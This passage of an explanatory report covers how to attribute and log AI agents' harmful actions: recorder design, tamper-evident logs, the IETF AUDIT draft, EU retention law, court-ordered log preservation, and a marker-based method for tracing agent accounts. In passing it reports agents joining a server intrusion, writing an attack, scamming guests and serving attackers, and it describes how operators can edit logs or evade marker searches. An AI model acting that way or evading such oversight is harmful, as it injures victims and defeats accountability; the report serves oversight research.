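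Accident investigators objected to the limits on the identification number while the EU was drafting its rules, because they feared that a record separated from its car would be hard to interpret. But whoever connects to a recorder in a wreck can usually read the licence plate, so the EU could leave identifiers out of the record. The missing digits matter mainly after the data leave the car and enter a research database.

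### Recording who was driving

Speed and braking data don't show whether a person or the car's software pressed the brake. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, therefore requires a separate recorder, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). The mandate of the UN group working on both kinds of recorder includes establishing the cause of a crash and the status of the automated system and the driver (Doherty, 2021, *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD*).

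According to NHTSA's 2026 rule, an event recorder saves a series of measurements, while a DSSAD saves time-stamped flags that distinguish human from machine operation. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* lists events that call for an entry, such as the driver turning the system on or off, the car leaving the conditions in which the system can operate, and the system's fallback response.

Suppose a car's flags record that the system took over at 14:02:10, asked the driver to resume control at 14:31:05 and handed over at 14:31:12, and that the car hit a barrier at 14:31:15. These four entries establish that a person was in control at impact, after the software had driven for 29 minutes. A court might still decide that three seconds gave the driver no fair chance, but it would know the order and timing of events. If control switched 20 times a day and each flag took 16 bytes, a year of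 flags would take up about 117 kilobytes and contain no speeds or locations.

According to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's working party on automated vehicles agreed that such data could help decide liability, but that this was not the requirement's main purpose. The United States has no equivalent requirement. NHTSA takes part in the UN negotiations and would have to begin its own rulemaking if the country voted for a global DSSAD rule.

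Recorders are already starting to store more than flags. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026. According to UN News (2026), these vehicles must store safety-relevant data and make it available for oversight. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an April proposal to require camera images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. Such images would help explain why the software failed to brake, but they would also show pedestrians and other drivers, who have no say over the record.

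CLEPA, the European car suppliers' association, objected to the volume of data, warning in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that excessive retention would raise storage costs and complicate vehicle design. Its reasons are commercial, but a short list of required fields would also suit passengers who want privacy.

### What the recorders contribute to investigations

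Event recorders give investigators measurements that they cannot get as accurately from a wreck, such as the change in velocity during the impact. EUDARTS adds that cars with antilock brakes and stability control may leave fewer skid marks, which investigators once relied on to estimate speed. In the best-known example, the inquiry into Toyota cars that accelerated without warning, NHTSA began collecting data from the cars' recorders in March 2010. The data helped it determine the causes of the crashes and support recalls.

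Nobody has a good estimate of how many lives event recorders save. NHTSA could not quantify their safety benefits when it created Part 563 or in 2024, because the data help only indirectly, through better car designs and regulations. According to EUDARTS, a study by the research organisation TRL for the European Commission found that the benefits of installing recorders exceeded the costs. The analysts in EUDARTS use recorder data in their work, so they have an interest in this finding, but they did not produce it.

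The data also have gaps. An individual commenter on the 2024 rule warned that the trigger may miss a collision with a pedestrian, because hitting a person barely slows a car. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety suggested that automatic emergency braking should also trigger the recorder, but NHTSA did not change the trigger. Timing is imprecise, so a reading labelled one second before the crash may come from any point between 1.1 seconds before it and the impact. The data also don't show whether the traffic light was red, so investigators must combine them with evidence from the road.

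### General Motors and continuous collection

An event recorder keeps no data from an uneventful drive, but many cars also send data to their manufacturers during ordinary driving. In January 2025 the FTC accused General Motors and its OnStar subsidiary of collecting, using and selling precise location and driving behaviour data from millions of vehicles without adequately notifying drivers or getting their consent. It noted that others can use such data to set insurance rates.

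The FTC alleged that General Motors had used a misleading process to enrol people in OnStar and its Smart Driver feature. The company settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC finalised its order in January 2026. For five years, General Motors may not disclose location or driver behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on people for lenders and insurers. For the order's full 20 years, it must get drivers' express consent before collecting, using or sharing data from their connected cars, with exceptions such as sending a car's location to emergency services. Drivers can request copies of their data, ask the company to delete it, and opt out of most collection.

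The order binds only General Motors, and after the five-year ban ends, the company could share driving data with consumer reporting agencies again if drivers agreed. The Driver Privacy Act does not prevent this, because it covers only data retained by an event recorder. It gives a car's owner ownership of a few seconds of crash data, but months of journey data could still leave the car under the terms of a subscription.

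Continuous data might show where a car was on the night of a hit-and-run too gentle to trigger its crash recorder, and the data survive if the car burns. But the company that holds the data has records on every driver, whether or not anything goes wrong, and may sell them.

### A crash recorder for agents

An agent's software could use the recorder's design. In the New York hotel case, the travel company's software would hold the agent's latest steps in a temporary buffer and save them if something went wrong. Possible triggers include a charge above the traveller's limit, a declined payment, the use of a login that nobody issued for the task, or a complaint from the hotel. If a trip went smoothly, the software would delete the steps.

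Every saved record would have the same fields, such as the time, the kind of action, the service, the amount, the software version and the permission the agent relied on. A standard list would let investigators compare records from different operators and let users know in advance what an operator could save about them. It would also leave out the contents of the traveller's inbox, which a full log of the agent's work might include. In the dispute over the suite, the price limit and the amount charged would settle the main question of fact.

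Control flags may be more useful to an investigator than any other field. Scott Shambaugh could only estimate the chance that the matplotlib agent had written its attack without direction. Flags that recorded each time the operator gave an instruction or approved an action would be direct evidence on that question, without revealing the operator's name or what the agent read. But a flag is good evidence only if the person it might incriminate cannot change it. A driver cannot easily edit the recorder a carmaker builds, whereas someone who runs an agent at home controls both the agent and its log.

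The choice of owner is harder for agents than for cars. If the operator, here the travel company, owned the record, it would control evidence about its own software's mistake, while a user who owned the record could keep it from a hotel that had suffered a loss. The Driver Privacy Act gives the record one owner and lets a court override that owner. This could work for agents if the owner may not delete a record after a trigger has saved it. Part 563 has a technical version of this rule, in which the recorder locks the data after an airbag fires.

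### Harm that surfaces weeks later

The recorder works because a car's accelerometer detects a crash within milliseconds, and the causes nearly always lie in the previous 20 seconds. An agent's software has no equivalent sensor for its mistakes. If an agent reserves the wrong room, the booking and payment still go through normally, and the mistake is discovered only when the traveller arrives.

Suppose the agent takes a step every 15 seconds and its buffer holds 200 steps, or 50 minutes of activity. If the traveller books in March and discovers the mistake in May, an agent working around the clock will have overwritten its buffer more than a thousand times. A buffer that covered two months would keep the evidence, but it would also hold every errand from that period, much like the driving histories that General Motors collected.

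The harm may also happen far from the recorder. A collision jolts the car that caused it, but when an agent breaks into a company's servers, the damage is there, and the agent's operator may notice nothing. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion three days before an alert at OpenAI led to the agents responsible. If OpenAI had kept only the last hour of the agents' activity, investigators could not have reconstructed how the agents came to join the attack. A victim's complaint could prompt the operator to save the record, but Hugging Face did not know where to send one.

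Nobody knows how long an agent's recording window should be. NHTSA could choose 20 seconds for vehicles because researchers had measured how long drivers' actions before a crash last. For an agent, the cause of an incident might be an email it read a week earlier and stored in its memory, and no comparable study has measured how far back such causes lie.

Fixed fields also reveal more about an agent's user than about a driver. A speed of 60 km/h reveals little about who was driving, but a field naming the service an agent used might show a cancer clinic. The EU's solution of leaving out identifiers would not work for agents. A crashed car can be identified from its licence plate, but an agent leaves no similar physical evidence, so nobody could match its record to the harm without an identifier.

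An operator could compromise by keeping some fields longer than others. After an hour, it might erase what the agent had read. It might keep the control flags, the amounts and a pseudonym for each service until a year had passed. A complaint would stop the erasure of whatever remained. In May, the traveller could establish that nobody had approved the price of the suite in March, although the operator would probably have already erased the record of why the agent chose it.

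## Logs of what an agent did

An operator can keep a log, a running list of what an agent received, what it did and what came back, instead of erasing these steps after an hour. A complete log could quickly settle the dispute over the New York suite, even though the traveller discovered the mistake two months after booking. But it would also record every other errand the agent ran in those months, including details about people who never used it.

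### One entry from a booking log

Suppose the travel company's software writes this entry when the agent reserves the suite. A tool call is an instruction from the model that the operator's software carries out, such as sending a reservation to a hotel.

| Field | Example | Use in attribution | Whom it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | March 14, 2026, 14:02:07 | Matches the entry to the hotel's record | The user, once an observer has many entries |
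| Account | Customer 88213 | Leads to the customer file, and so to a name | The user |
| Instance | Run 7c19 | Separates this copy of the agent from the others | The user, if the same number recurs |
| Input | "Book a good hotel in New York, May 14 to 17. My sister is having surgery nearby." | Not needed to find out who acted | The user and the sister |
| Tool call | Reserve a suite, three nights, $1,350 a night | Identifies the action | The user |
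| Result | Confirmed, reference HX-20417 | Ties the entry to one reservation | The user, to anyone who can look up the reference |
| Authorisation | Hotels up to $450 a night, from 13:40 to 18:00 | Shows whether the agent exceeded its limit | The user's budget |

The time, tool call and result connect the reservation to run 7c19, and the account field connects that run to a customer. The authorisation matters for deciding who should pay.

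The input reveals the most private information and is the least useful for attribution. It still has some value as evidence, because without it nobody could check whether the traveller had asked for a suite. But the sister never used the agent, and she probably doesn't know that a travel company has a record of her operation.

### Operator, vendor and service logs

The operator can keep the fullest log because it runs the software, but it may also be at fault. The vendor's log often contains both the model's instruction and the result, because the software usually sends the hotel's reply back to the model so that the model can choose the next step. However, the vendor receives only the software's version of the reply, and faulty software could report a booking that never happened.

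The hotel's log records the request as it arrived, but not the traveller's instructions or price limit. It is useful because the hotel keeps it independently of the travel company. If the two disagree about money but both logged a request for a suite at 14:02:07, neither can easily deny the request.

European data protection law mostly doesn't apply to purely personal activity, so no regulator will ask to see the log of someone who runs an agent and a model at home.

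### How a hash chain exposes an edit

An operator can easily change a log on its own computer. The travel company could raise the traveller's recorded limit from $450 to $1,350 after the complaint, and the agent would appear to have obeyed. Hood's protocol draft guards against this by storing a hash of the previous record in each record.

A toy version with small numbers shows how the protection works. Let m be the number in each entry and h the code that the software stores with it. The software multiplies the previous code by 10, adds m, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder:

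h₁ = m₁ mod 97, and after that hᵢ = (10 × hᵢ₋₁ + mᵢ) mod 97

The first entry is the limit, 450, which leaves a remainder of 62. The second is the price per night, 1,350, so the sum is 620 + 1,350 = 1,970, which leaves 30. The third is the total charge, 4,050, so the sum is 300 + 4,050 = 4,350, which leaves 82.

| Entry | Original | Code | After the edit | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Price limit | 450 | 62 | 1,350 | 89 |
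| 2. Price per night | 1,350 | 30 | 1,350 | 9 |
| 3. Total charge | 4,050 | 82 | 4,050 | 66 |

The company changed only the first entry, but every code after it changed too. The toy formula is easy to cheat, because a limit of $547 also gives 62. A real hash function such as SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible codes, far too many for anyone to find another entry with the same code by trial and error.

The company can recalculate all the codes after its edit, and the new chain, 89, 9, 66, is consistent. Better arithmetic can't fix this weakness. The edit can be detected only if somebody outside the company already has the number 82. The company could send the latest code to the hotel with each booking, or register it with an independent service that adds entries to a list, never removes them and issues a receipt for each one. Engineers call such a list a transparency log.

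### Disclosing one entry without the rest

The hotel needs to see the price limit, but not the reason for the trip. This is possible with a commitment, which is a fingerprint that fixes some content without revealing it.

For each field, the software picks a long random number, r, joins it to the text of the field, m, and stores the hash of the two:

c = H(r, m)

The shared log holds only the seven values of c, one for each field, while the operator keeps the text and the random numbers private. To prove the limit, the operator gives the hotel the text of the authorisation field and its random number r. The hotel recomputes c and compares it with the value in the log. The hotel still can't read the other six fields.

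The random number keeps the hotel from guessing the nightly limit. The limit is probably a multiple of $50 up to $1,000, which leaves only 20 possibilities. If the log held a hash of the limit alone, the hotel could hash all 20 and see which one matched.

The hotel must also check that the entry belongs to the log whose hash an outsider holds. In a simple chain, this means computing every later hash. Large logs instead use a tree, which combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash covers the whole log. In a log of about a million entries, the proof for one entry needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

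Disclosing only some log entries can mislead. The company might show the hotel an entry in which the traveller raised the limit to $1,500 at 13:50, and withhold one from 13:58 in which the traveller lowered it again. If the type and time of each entry stay readable, the hotel can see that there was a second change and demand to see that entry.

Commitments also make deletion easier. Once the operator destroys the text and the random number, nobody can use the code left in the log to find out what it covered. In 2018 guidance on blockchains, where entries are permanent, the French data protection authority, CNIL, considered that destroying the secret part of a commitment comes close to erasing the data.

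### Linking logs held by different companies

A tamper-evident log covers one company's part of the work. Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT want to connect the parts. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft they submitted to the IETF, starts with an example in which a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. The user cannot tell which of the three agents went wrong, so they don't know whom to ask for a refund.

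Under the proposal, each party records its own behaviour, using four kinds of record:

- Interaction records hold what passes between the user and the agent, such as requests, approvals and refusals.
- Action records describe each step at the point where it takes effect. The airline would record the request that reached it, whatever the agent reported.
- Delegation records show who gave authority to whom, for what, and with which limits.
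- Authorisation transition records show each change in what the agent may do, including when a permission begins, widens, narrows or expires.

Every record includes a trace identifier shared across the whole task and a pointer to the event that led to it. An auditor with access to the records can then trace the ticket from the airline back to the user's request.

In one of the draft's sample records, an agent creates a calendar event at 10:00. In another with the same trace identifier, the user approves permission to write to the calendar at 10:02. The two records are separate illustrations, so the order is probably an accident, but in a real log it would show an auditor that the agent had acted two minutes before it was allowed to.

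Kühlewind and Birkholz treat the agent as untrusted and want a separate auditing service to store and sign the records. For stronger evidence, a record can include attestation, which is a signed statement of what software was running and in what configuration. The auditing service can also register the record in a transparency log. Both are optional. In a variant that takes fewer resources, each agent's operator keeps its own store and exchanges records with the other side, which requires more trust in the operator.

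The design does not protect against a service that refuses to record what happened. It also fails if the operators of every part collude to keep false records that agree with one another. Collusion seems unlikely in the travel dispute, because the airline and the operator of the user's agent have little reason to falsify their records in the same way. It is a bigger concern where one company operates every part.

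### The draft's privacy provisions

Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that these records contain a lot of information about the user, the user's intentions and the data the agent handled. Their main safeguard, described above, is that a transparency log would hold only a hash of a conversation, while the text would stay elsewhere under the operator's control. Registration still reveals that something happened at a certain time.

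The trace identifier is harder to make private because it lets the companies involved, as well as an auditor, follow a task from one company to the next. A service that receives it can also learn roughly how large the task is, which agents have already taken part and how the work was divided. The draft warns that companies already use similar data from ordinary system monitoring to profile accounts.

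It suggests several remedies. The operator could encrypt the identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it. It could give each service a different identifier, as with the pairwise pseudonyms for the clinic and the landlord. Or, when a task leaves the organisation, it could replace the list of earlier participants with a meaningless code and keep the key inside the organisation.

The draft offers separate identifiers only where services don't need to match their records. This is a significant limit, because the architecture is designed for matching records. Encrypting identifiers so that only an auditor can read them is more promising, provided that the encrypted text differs each time. If every service received the same encrypted text, that text would itself be a global identifier. If the text differs, only the auditor could link the user's errands.

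The sample records apply none of these protections. The action record names "user-123" in two places, and the sample access token, which the agent presents to the calendar service, contains the same label. The draft describes its field names as placeholders, so a standard could differ. But developers often copy examples, and using the same label for a person across services would reveal most of what the privacy section is meant to protect.

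One proposed component would let auditors search stored records by session, agent, tool, time range or principal, meaning the person the agent acts for. Searching by principal would return everything an agent did for that person. The draft calls for authorisation and privacy controls on these searches but leaves the details to later documents.

### The proposed working group

Kühlewind and Birkholz first submitted the architecture in May 2026 and proposed an IETF working group to develop it. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), they and Pam Dingle of Microsoft asked for a "birds of a feather" (BoF) session, which the IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* describes as an initial discussion of a topic. They expected about 100 people. The request listed six existing groups whose technology overlapped with the proposal, including the groups for OAuth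 and for signed requests from bots.

The IETF declined the request on July 6 without recording a reason in its public history. Kühlewind and Birkholz revised the draft in September, and a BoF was held at the IETF's November 14–20 meeting in San Francisco. The agenda gave it 90 minutes, including 30 for open discussion of what a group should cover and ten for an overview of the architecture, which included privacy and the difference between logging and auditing. Speakers presented use cases for consumers, for companies setting up cloud services, and for audio and text conversations.

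According to the agenda, this was not a working group meeting. The September draft is an individual submission with no formal standing in the IETF's standards process, and it expires in March 2027 unless updated.

The charter that Kühlewind and Birkholz proposed in May would have the group write an architecture, data formats, extensions to existing protocols and advice on deployment. It excludes auditing policies and compliance frameworks. The standards could therefore make records readable across companies without specifying how long a company keeps them or who may search them. Flanagan, who was at the San Francisco meeting, compares the risk to cross-site tracking on the web, which engineers have spent years trying to limit.

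### Six months of logs under the AI Act

Two European Union laws address the questions that the charter leaves open. The AI Act requires logs for systems it classes as high-risk. These include stand-alone systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The class would normally include an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that books hotels.

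Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and check how it operates. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

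Article 19 covers providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their name. Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use it professionally, roughly the operators in the travel example. Both must keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months.

Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, allows an organisation to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. The organisation may keep the data in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires, but the article sets no fixed time limit.

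The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. An employer that uses an agent to rank applicants can rely on the Act to justify keeping logs for six months, but would need its own reason to keep them longer. The Act also has few rules on which fields to keep, so data minimisation can determine much of that. The employer might log the time, the software version, a pseudonym for the applicant, the score and the name of the person who reviewed it. The applicant's CV is presumably already on file, so copying it into every entry would add little.

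In 2021 CNIL had already recommended a similar period, six months to a year in most cases, for keeping ordinary computer logs, which show who opened or changed personal data. Its security guide also warns against using these logs for other purposes, and says that using them to count employees' working hours, for example, is unlawful. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, said in October 2025 that it was preparing joint guidelines with the European Commission on how the AI Act and data protection law interact.

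The logging duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amending regulation, which entered into force on July 27 according to Cooley, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to write the technical standards that companies will use to show compliance, according to Data Protection Report (2026). Until the duties apply, European operators must obey the limits on how long they keep personal data, but not the AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs.

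### The New York Times v. OpenAI

A court can require a company to keep logs past their usual retention period. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence that the chatbot had reproduced their work. OpenAI had kept the logs for other reasons, such as showing users their past conversations and detecting abuse.

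On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output log data that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. The publishers had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats.

OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, but it now had to keep them indefinitely for people using the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and for many businesses that used its models through its API. The company called the demand sweeping and unnecessary, and said it conflicted with its privacy commitments to users. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected its objections in June. Users who tried to join the case to protect their own chats also failed.

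The duty to preserve new data ended on September 26, 2025, after about four and a half months, except for certain accounts the publishers had flagged. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved under the order.

The publishers also asked to read a sample of 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million. On November 7, Wang ordered the company to hand over the 20 million after removing identifying details. The conversations came from consumer accounts and dated from December 2022 to November 2024.

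OpenAI then objected to producing the whole sample, arguing that more than 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant to the case, which would leave at most 2,000 relevant ones in 20 million. It proposed searching the sample itself and handing over only conversations that involved the publishers' work. The publishers replied that they needed the rest too, to test OpenAI's defences and to measure how often the chatbot reproduced articles. Both arguments have some merit. A search for known articles cannot by itself give an overall rate, but a much smaller random sample might.

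Wang refused to reconsider in December, and Stein upheld the decision on January 5, 2026. The court relied on the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and an order restricting who could see the logs. Stein also distinguished the chats from secretly recorded phone calls because users had voluntarily submitted their chats to OpenAI.

Removing names protects people less when the text describes their lives. The request in the sample entry contains no name, but it gives the dates of a woman's operation, the city and the fact that she has a sibling. A lawyer bound by a court order is unlikely to try to find her. The larger risk is that more people will handle the same material, and the users who wrote it had no say in that.

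The case concerned conversations with a chatbot, but vendors hold agents' model calls in similar systems. An agent's logs may be more revealing, because they include what the agent read as well as what the user typed. The preservation order did not cover customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data, because OpenAI had no data of theirs to preserve.

### What vendors keep

Retention periods differ by vendor and product, and companies change them often. Under policies published in 2025, OpenAI kept the inputs and outputs of business customers' model calls for up to 30 days by default, to detect abuse. Google kept those from its Gemini API for 55 days. OpenAI could keep deleted conversations and screenshots from Operator, its early web-browsing agent, for up to 90 days, longer than it kept deleted conversations from its chatbot.

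Anthropic changed its consumer terms in August 2025. It would keep conversations for up to five years if the user allowed training on them, and for 30 days if not. If its safety systems flagged a conversation as a violation, it could keep the text for up to two years and the systems' scores for up to seven.

The traveller booked on March 14 and arrived on May 14, 61 days later. Logs kept for 30 or 55 days would be gone by then. If the travel company had lost its own records, a six-month log at the vendor would still show the model's input and the booking instructions it sent to the software.

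Some business customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the vendor does not store the content of a request after processing it. Hospitals and banks have good reason to want this. The contracts usually make exceptions, such as for data the law requires the vendor to store or for the results of safety checks. Features that need the vendor to remember earlier steps, such as long tasks that run in the background, may be unavailable to these customers.

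Under a zero-retention contract, the operator has to keep the record of what its agent did. The vendor's billing records may show that an account made a call at 14:02, but the vendor has no text to compare with a victim's evidence, which limits any search of its logs for the agent responsible. If the operator also keeps no log, the agent's decisions are practically impossible to reconstruct. The AI Act's minimum retention period would rule this out for a high-risk agent whose logs the operator controls, but it will not apply to most agents.

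### Studying logs in aggregate

Vendors also want to learn from logs without having staff read them. In *Clio* (2024), Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic described a system in which a language model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details. The software then groups similar summaries, drops groups with too few users or conversations, and has the model write a title and description for each remaining group. Analysts would see that many people ask for help with job applications, without seeing any one person's application.

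In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that it can describe broad patterns, although real conversations are messier than ones a model has written. The test didn't measure whether an analyst could trace a particular person.

Clio's privacy depends on a model following instructions and on the minimum group size. A stricter approach uses differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what analysts see. Let D and D′ be two sets of logs that differ in one conversation, and let M be the analysis. For any set of possible results S, the analysis must satisfy:

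P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S) + δ

A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. With ε = 1, a result that has a 1% chance without a person's conversation has at most about a 2.7% chance with it, plus δ, so an observer learns little about whether the conversation was included. *Urania* (2025), by Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google, applied this guarantee to chatbot logs by adding random noise when grouping conversations and choosing keywords, and by having the model write its summaries from the keywords alone. The noise also hides unusual conversations, so the method is better for studying common uses than for finding rare abuse.

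Aggregate analysis is seriously limited for attribution, because one agent that booked one wrong suite will never form a group, and a system that could single it out would no longer protect its user. It can help when many accounts behave alike. Anthropic reported using Clio to find a network of accounts that produced spam with similarly worded requests. For this kind of safety work, the company allowed a small number of authorised staff to trace a group back to individual accounts, which was possible only because Anthropic still held the conversations and the accounts they came from.

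## Finding the account through the company that runs the model

A vendor's logs often contain the account behind an agent, but a victim has no good way to search them. The victim knows what the agent did and roughly when, but the vendor may have been serving thousands of sessions at that moment. Chocron and colleagues designed a protocol for finding the account without requiring the agent to show any identifier. An authorised party puts distinctive content in front of the agent, and the vendor then searches its logs for that content.

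### From a marker to an account

Suppose an agent is messaging a hotel's guests and pressing them to pay a fake deposit. The hotel reports this to an authority that vendors have agreed to deal with, such as a police unit, a platform's abuse team or an internet infrastructure company. The search then has five steps:

1. The authority works out what the agent reads. It draws up a list of possible markers that would look ordinary there, picks a few at random and keeps the choice secret.
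2. It puts the chosen markers where the agent will read them. If the agent answers messages, the authority can simply write to it. Otherwise it must predict where the agent will go next, place the markers there and set up an alert that goes off when the agent reads them.
3. It notes the time and sends the markers to every participating vendor, because it doesn't know which one the agent uses. It also specifies a short time window, with some allowance for delays and inaccurate clocks.
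4. Each vendor checks the sessions that were active in that window and counts how many of the markers each one received. It ranks the sessions that contain enough of them and looks up their accounts.
5. The vendor can warn the customer, slow the account down or suspend it. It can also pass the candidates to the authority for an investigation or a legal demand.

If the prediction in step 2 is wrong, the alert never goes off and the authority has nothing to send, so time is lost but nobody is accused. The vendor's workload depends on how many sessions it was serving in the window, not on the size of its archive.

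The search ends at an account, so an investigator may still need the operator's customer records to find the user.

### Exact text and markers of meaning

The simplest marker is an exact piece of text, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a reply to the agent. The last six characters of that code have about 2.2 billion (36⁶) possible values, so another session is very unlikely to contain the same code within the same few minutes.

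Exact text can get lost by accident. For example, a voice agent may transcribe the code incorrectly. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use markers of meaning, which are properties of the content such as a caller's mood, a habit of speech, or the purpose and layout of a web page. A small AI model trained to recognise these properties scores each session for them.

Many callers are angry, so a single property like that can't identify anyone. The authority therefore chooses a combination of k properties, and the vendor reports a session if it finds at least m of them. The conversation tests used a list of 30 properties, which allows 142,506 combinations of five.

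The value of m sets the balance between missing the right session and reporting wrong ones. As an illustration, suppose each of five chosen properties appears by chance in a fifth of ordinary sessions, independently of the others. The share of ordinary sessions that match is then the sum, for every j from m to 5, of

C(5, j) × 0.2ʲ × 0.8⁵⁻ʲ

where C(5, j) is the number of ways to pick j properties out of five. This comes to 5.8% for m = 3 and 0.7% for m = 4. Real properties tend to occur together, so researchers have to measure the rate of false matches instead of calculating it this way.

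### Tests in three settings

Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol on conversations, web pages and hacking exercises. A language model wrote the conversations, which covered everyday requests for help. The web pages came from Common Crawl, a public web archive. In the hacking exercises, an agent built on a small open-weight model tried to break into 15 practice websites.

The search found every exact marker that reached the model, whether a reference code placed in a conversation or a random code placed in a practice website's response. Software that cleans up web pages before an agent reads them sometimes removed the markers, but the visible ones charted by Chocron and colleagues still got through more than 60% of the time.

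Markers of meaning were less precise. These are the results for combinations of five:

| Setting | Unmarked items tested | Markers needed (m) | Marked items found | Unmarked items wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | About 200,000 | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Web pages | About 200,000 | 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% |
| Conversations | 180,000 | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 150 | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

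Larger combinations worked better in conversations. With nine markers and m = 4, the search found 99.4% of the marked conversations. An operator can lower recovery by altering what the agent reads, though the effect varies by setting. Doing so also makes the agent somewhat worse at its work.

The web results may overstate how well the method works. The marked pages were longer than the unmarked ones, and Chocron and colleagues did not compare pages of equal length, so the extra text may account for some of the successful matches. The hacking exercises have the same problem, and one session in 150 also changes their false-match rate by 0.7 percentage points. Each unmarked item in the web test was a single page, but a research agent may read 100 pages in one session, which gives chance matches many more opportunities.

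### One marked session among 1,000

The number of wrong matches depends on both the 10.6% false-match rate at m = 4 and the number of sessions the vendor searches. If 1,000 web sessions were active in the window and one belonged to the agent, the other 999 would produce about 999 × 0.106 = 106 wrong matches. The right session would probably match too, but fewer than one in 100 matches would be correct.

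At m = 5, the number of wrong matches falls to 999 × 0.02, or about 20, and the right session is missing from the list about one time in seven. At the thresholds in the table, the same calculation gives 15 wrong matches for conversations and 36 for hacking exercises.

Ranking the matches by how many markers they contain helps a little. Of the 106 wrong matches at m = 4, about 20 would contain all five markers and the rest only four, so a reviewer could start with the sessions that contain all five. The right session would usually be among them, but the reviewer could not tell it from the roughly 20 wrong ones by marker count.

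A large vendor may have far more than 1,000 sessions in a window. With 100,000 sessions, even the stricter threshold gives about 2,000 wrong matches. The authority is also sending the same markers to other vendors, and every match on their lists would be wrong.

If the authority can reach the agent a second time, it can repeat the search with new markers and keep only the accounts that match twice. If the same 1,000 accounts were active both times and the errors were independent, the 20 wrong matches at m = 5 would shrink to 999 × 0.02², or about 0.4. The chance of finding the right account would fall to 0.863², or about 74%. Assuming independent errors is optimistic, because a customer whose agent always reads long and varied pages would tend to match both times.

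These numbers matter most to the customers who did nothing wrong. To check 106 matches by hand, the vendor's staff would have to look at what 106 unrelated people's agents were doing, and those agents could have been reading their users' email or comparing clinics for them. If the vendor gave the whole list to the police, those customers would become suspects because their agents had read a certain kind of web page. Automatically suspending every match would cut off 106 customers to stop one.

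Chocron and colleagues say that vendors should review matches before acting on them and set the threshold according to how much harm a false match would do. Review is hard to do well at scale. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, for all kinds of reasons. Customers appealed 398,000 of those bans, and the company reversed 42,000. An exact marker avoids most of this difficulty because a random code should match only the session that received it.

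### The privacy case and its conditions

The protocol has a privacy advantage over identifiers and registers. Nobody has to sign up, and an agent that books a hotel or visits a clinic's website reveals nothing extra to the hotel or clinic. The vendor searches its logs only after someone reports harm, and only within a narrow time window. The search runs on the vendor's own systems, so the authority never sees the sessions that didn't match. The protocol puts logs the vendor already holds to a new use, but it creates no new records.

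This advantage depends on the vendor searching honestly, even when the evidence points to a valuable customer or to the vendor itself, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The vendor must also verify who is sending each request, refuse requests with no legitimate basis, limit the number of requests, keep a record for auditors, and not warn the operator. It must still have the logs, which it won't for customers whose contracts forbid it to store their data.

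This method can't trace agents whose operators run the model on their own computers. Companies that host open-weight models for others can take part, so fewer agents are untraceable than the number of open-weight models suggests. Chocron and colleagues expect many malicious operators to keep using hosted models because these are the most capable. They cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's coding agent against roughly 30 targets. People who want to avoid detection can still run models on their own computers, and this gets easier as downloadable models improve.

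Vetting requests matters because an authority doesn't always need to plant a marker. Chocron and colleagues note that any long enough passage can serve as an exact marker if it is unique within the window. An authority could therefore copy a paragraph from a page about abortion, or from a call to join a protest, and request every account whose agent read it that afternoon. The vendor would run the same search as it would for the hotel's scammer, so only the rules about who may request a search, and for what reason, would prevent this.

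### Searching for a person by their prompts

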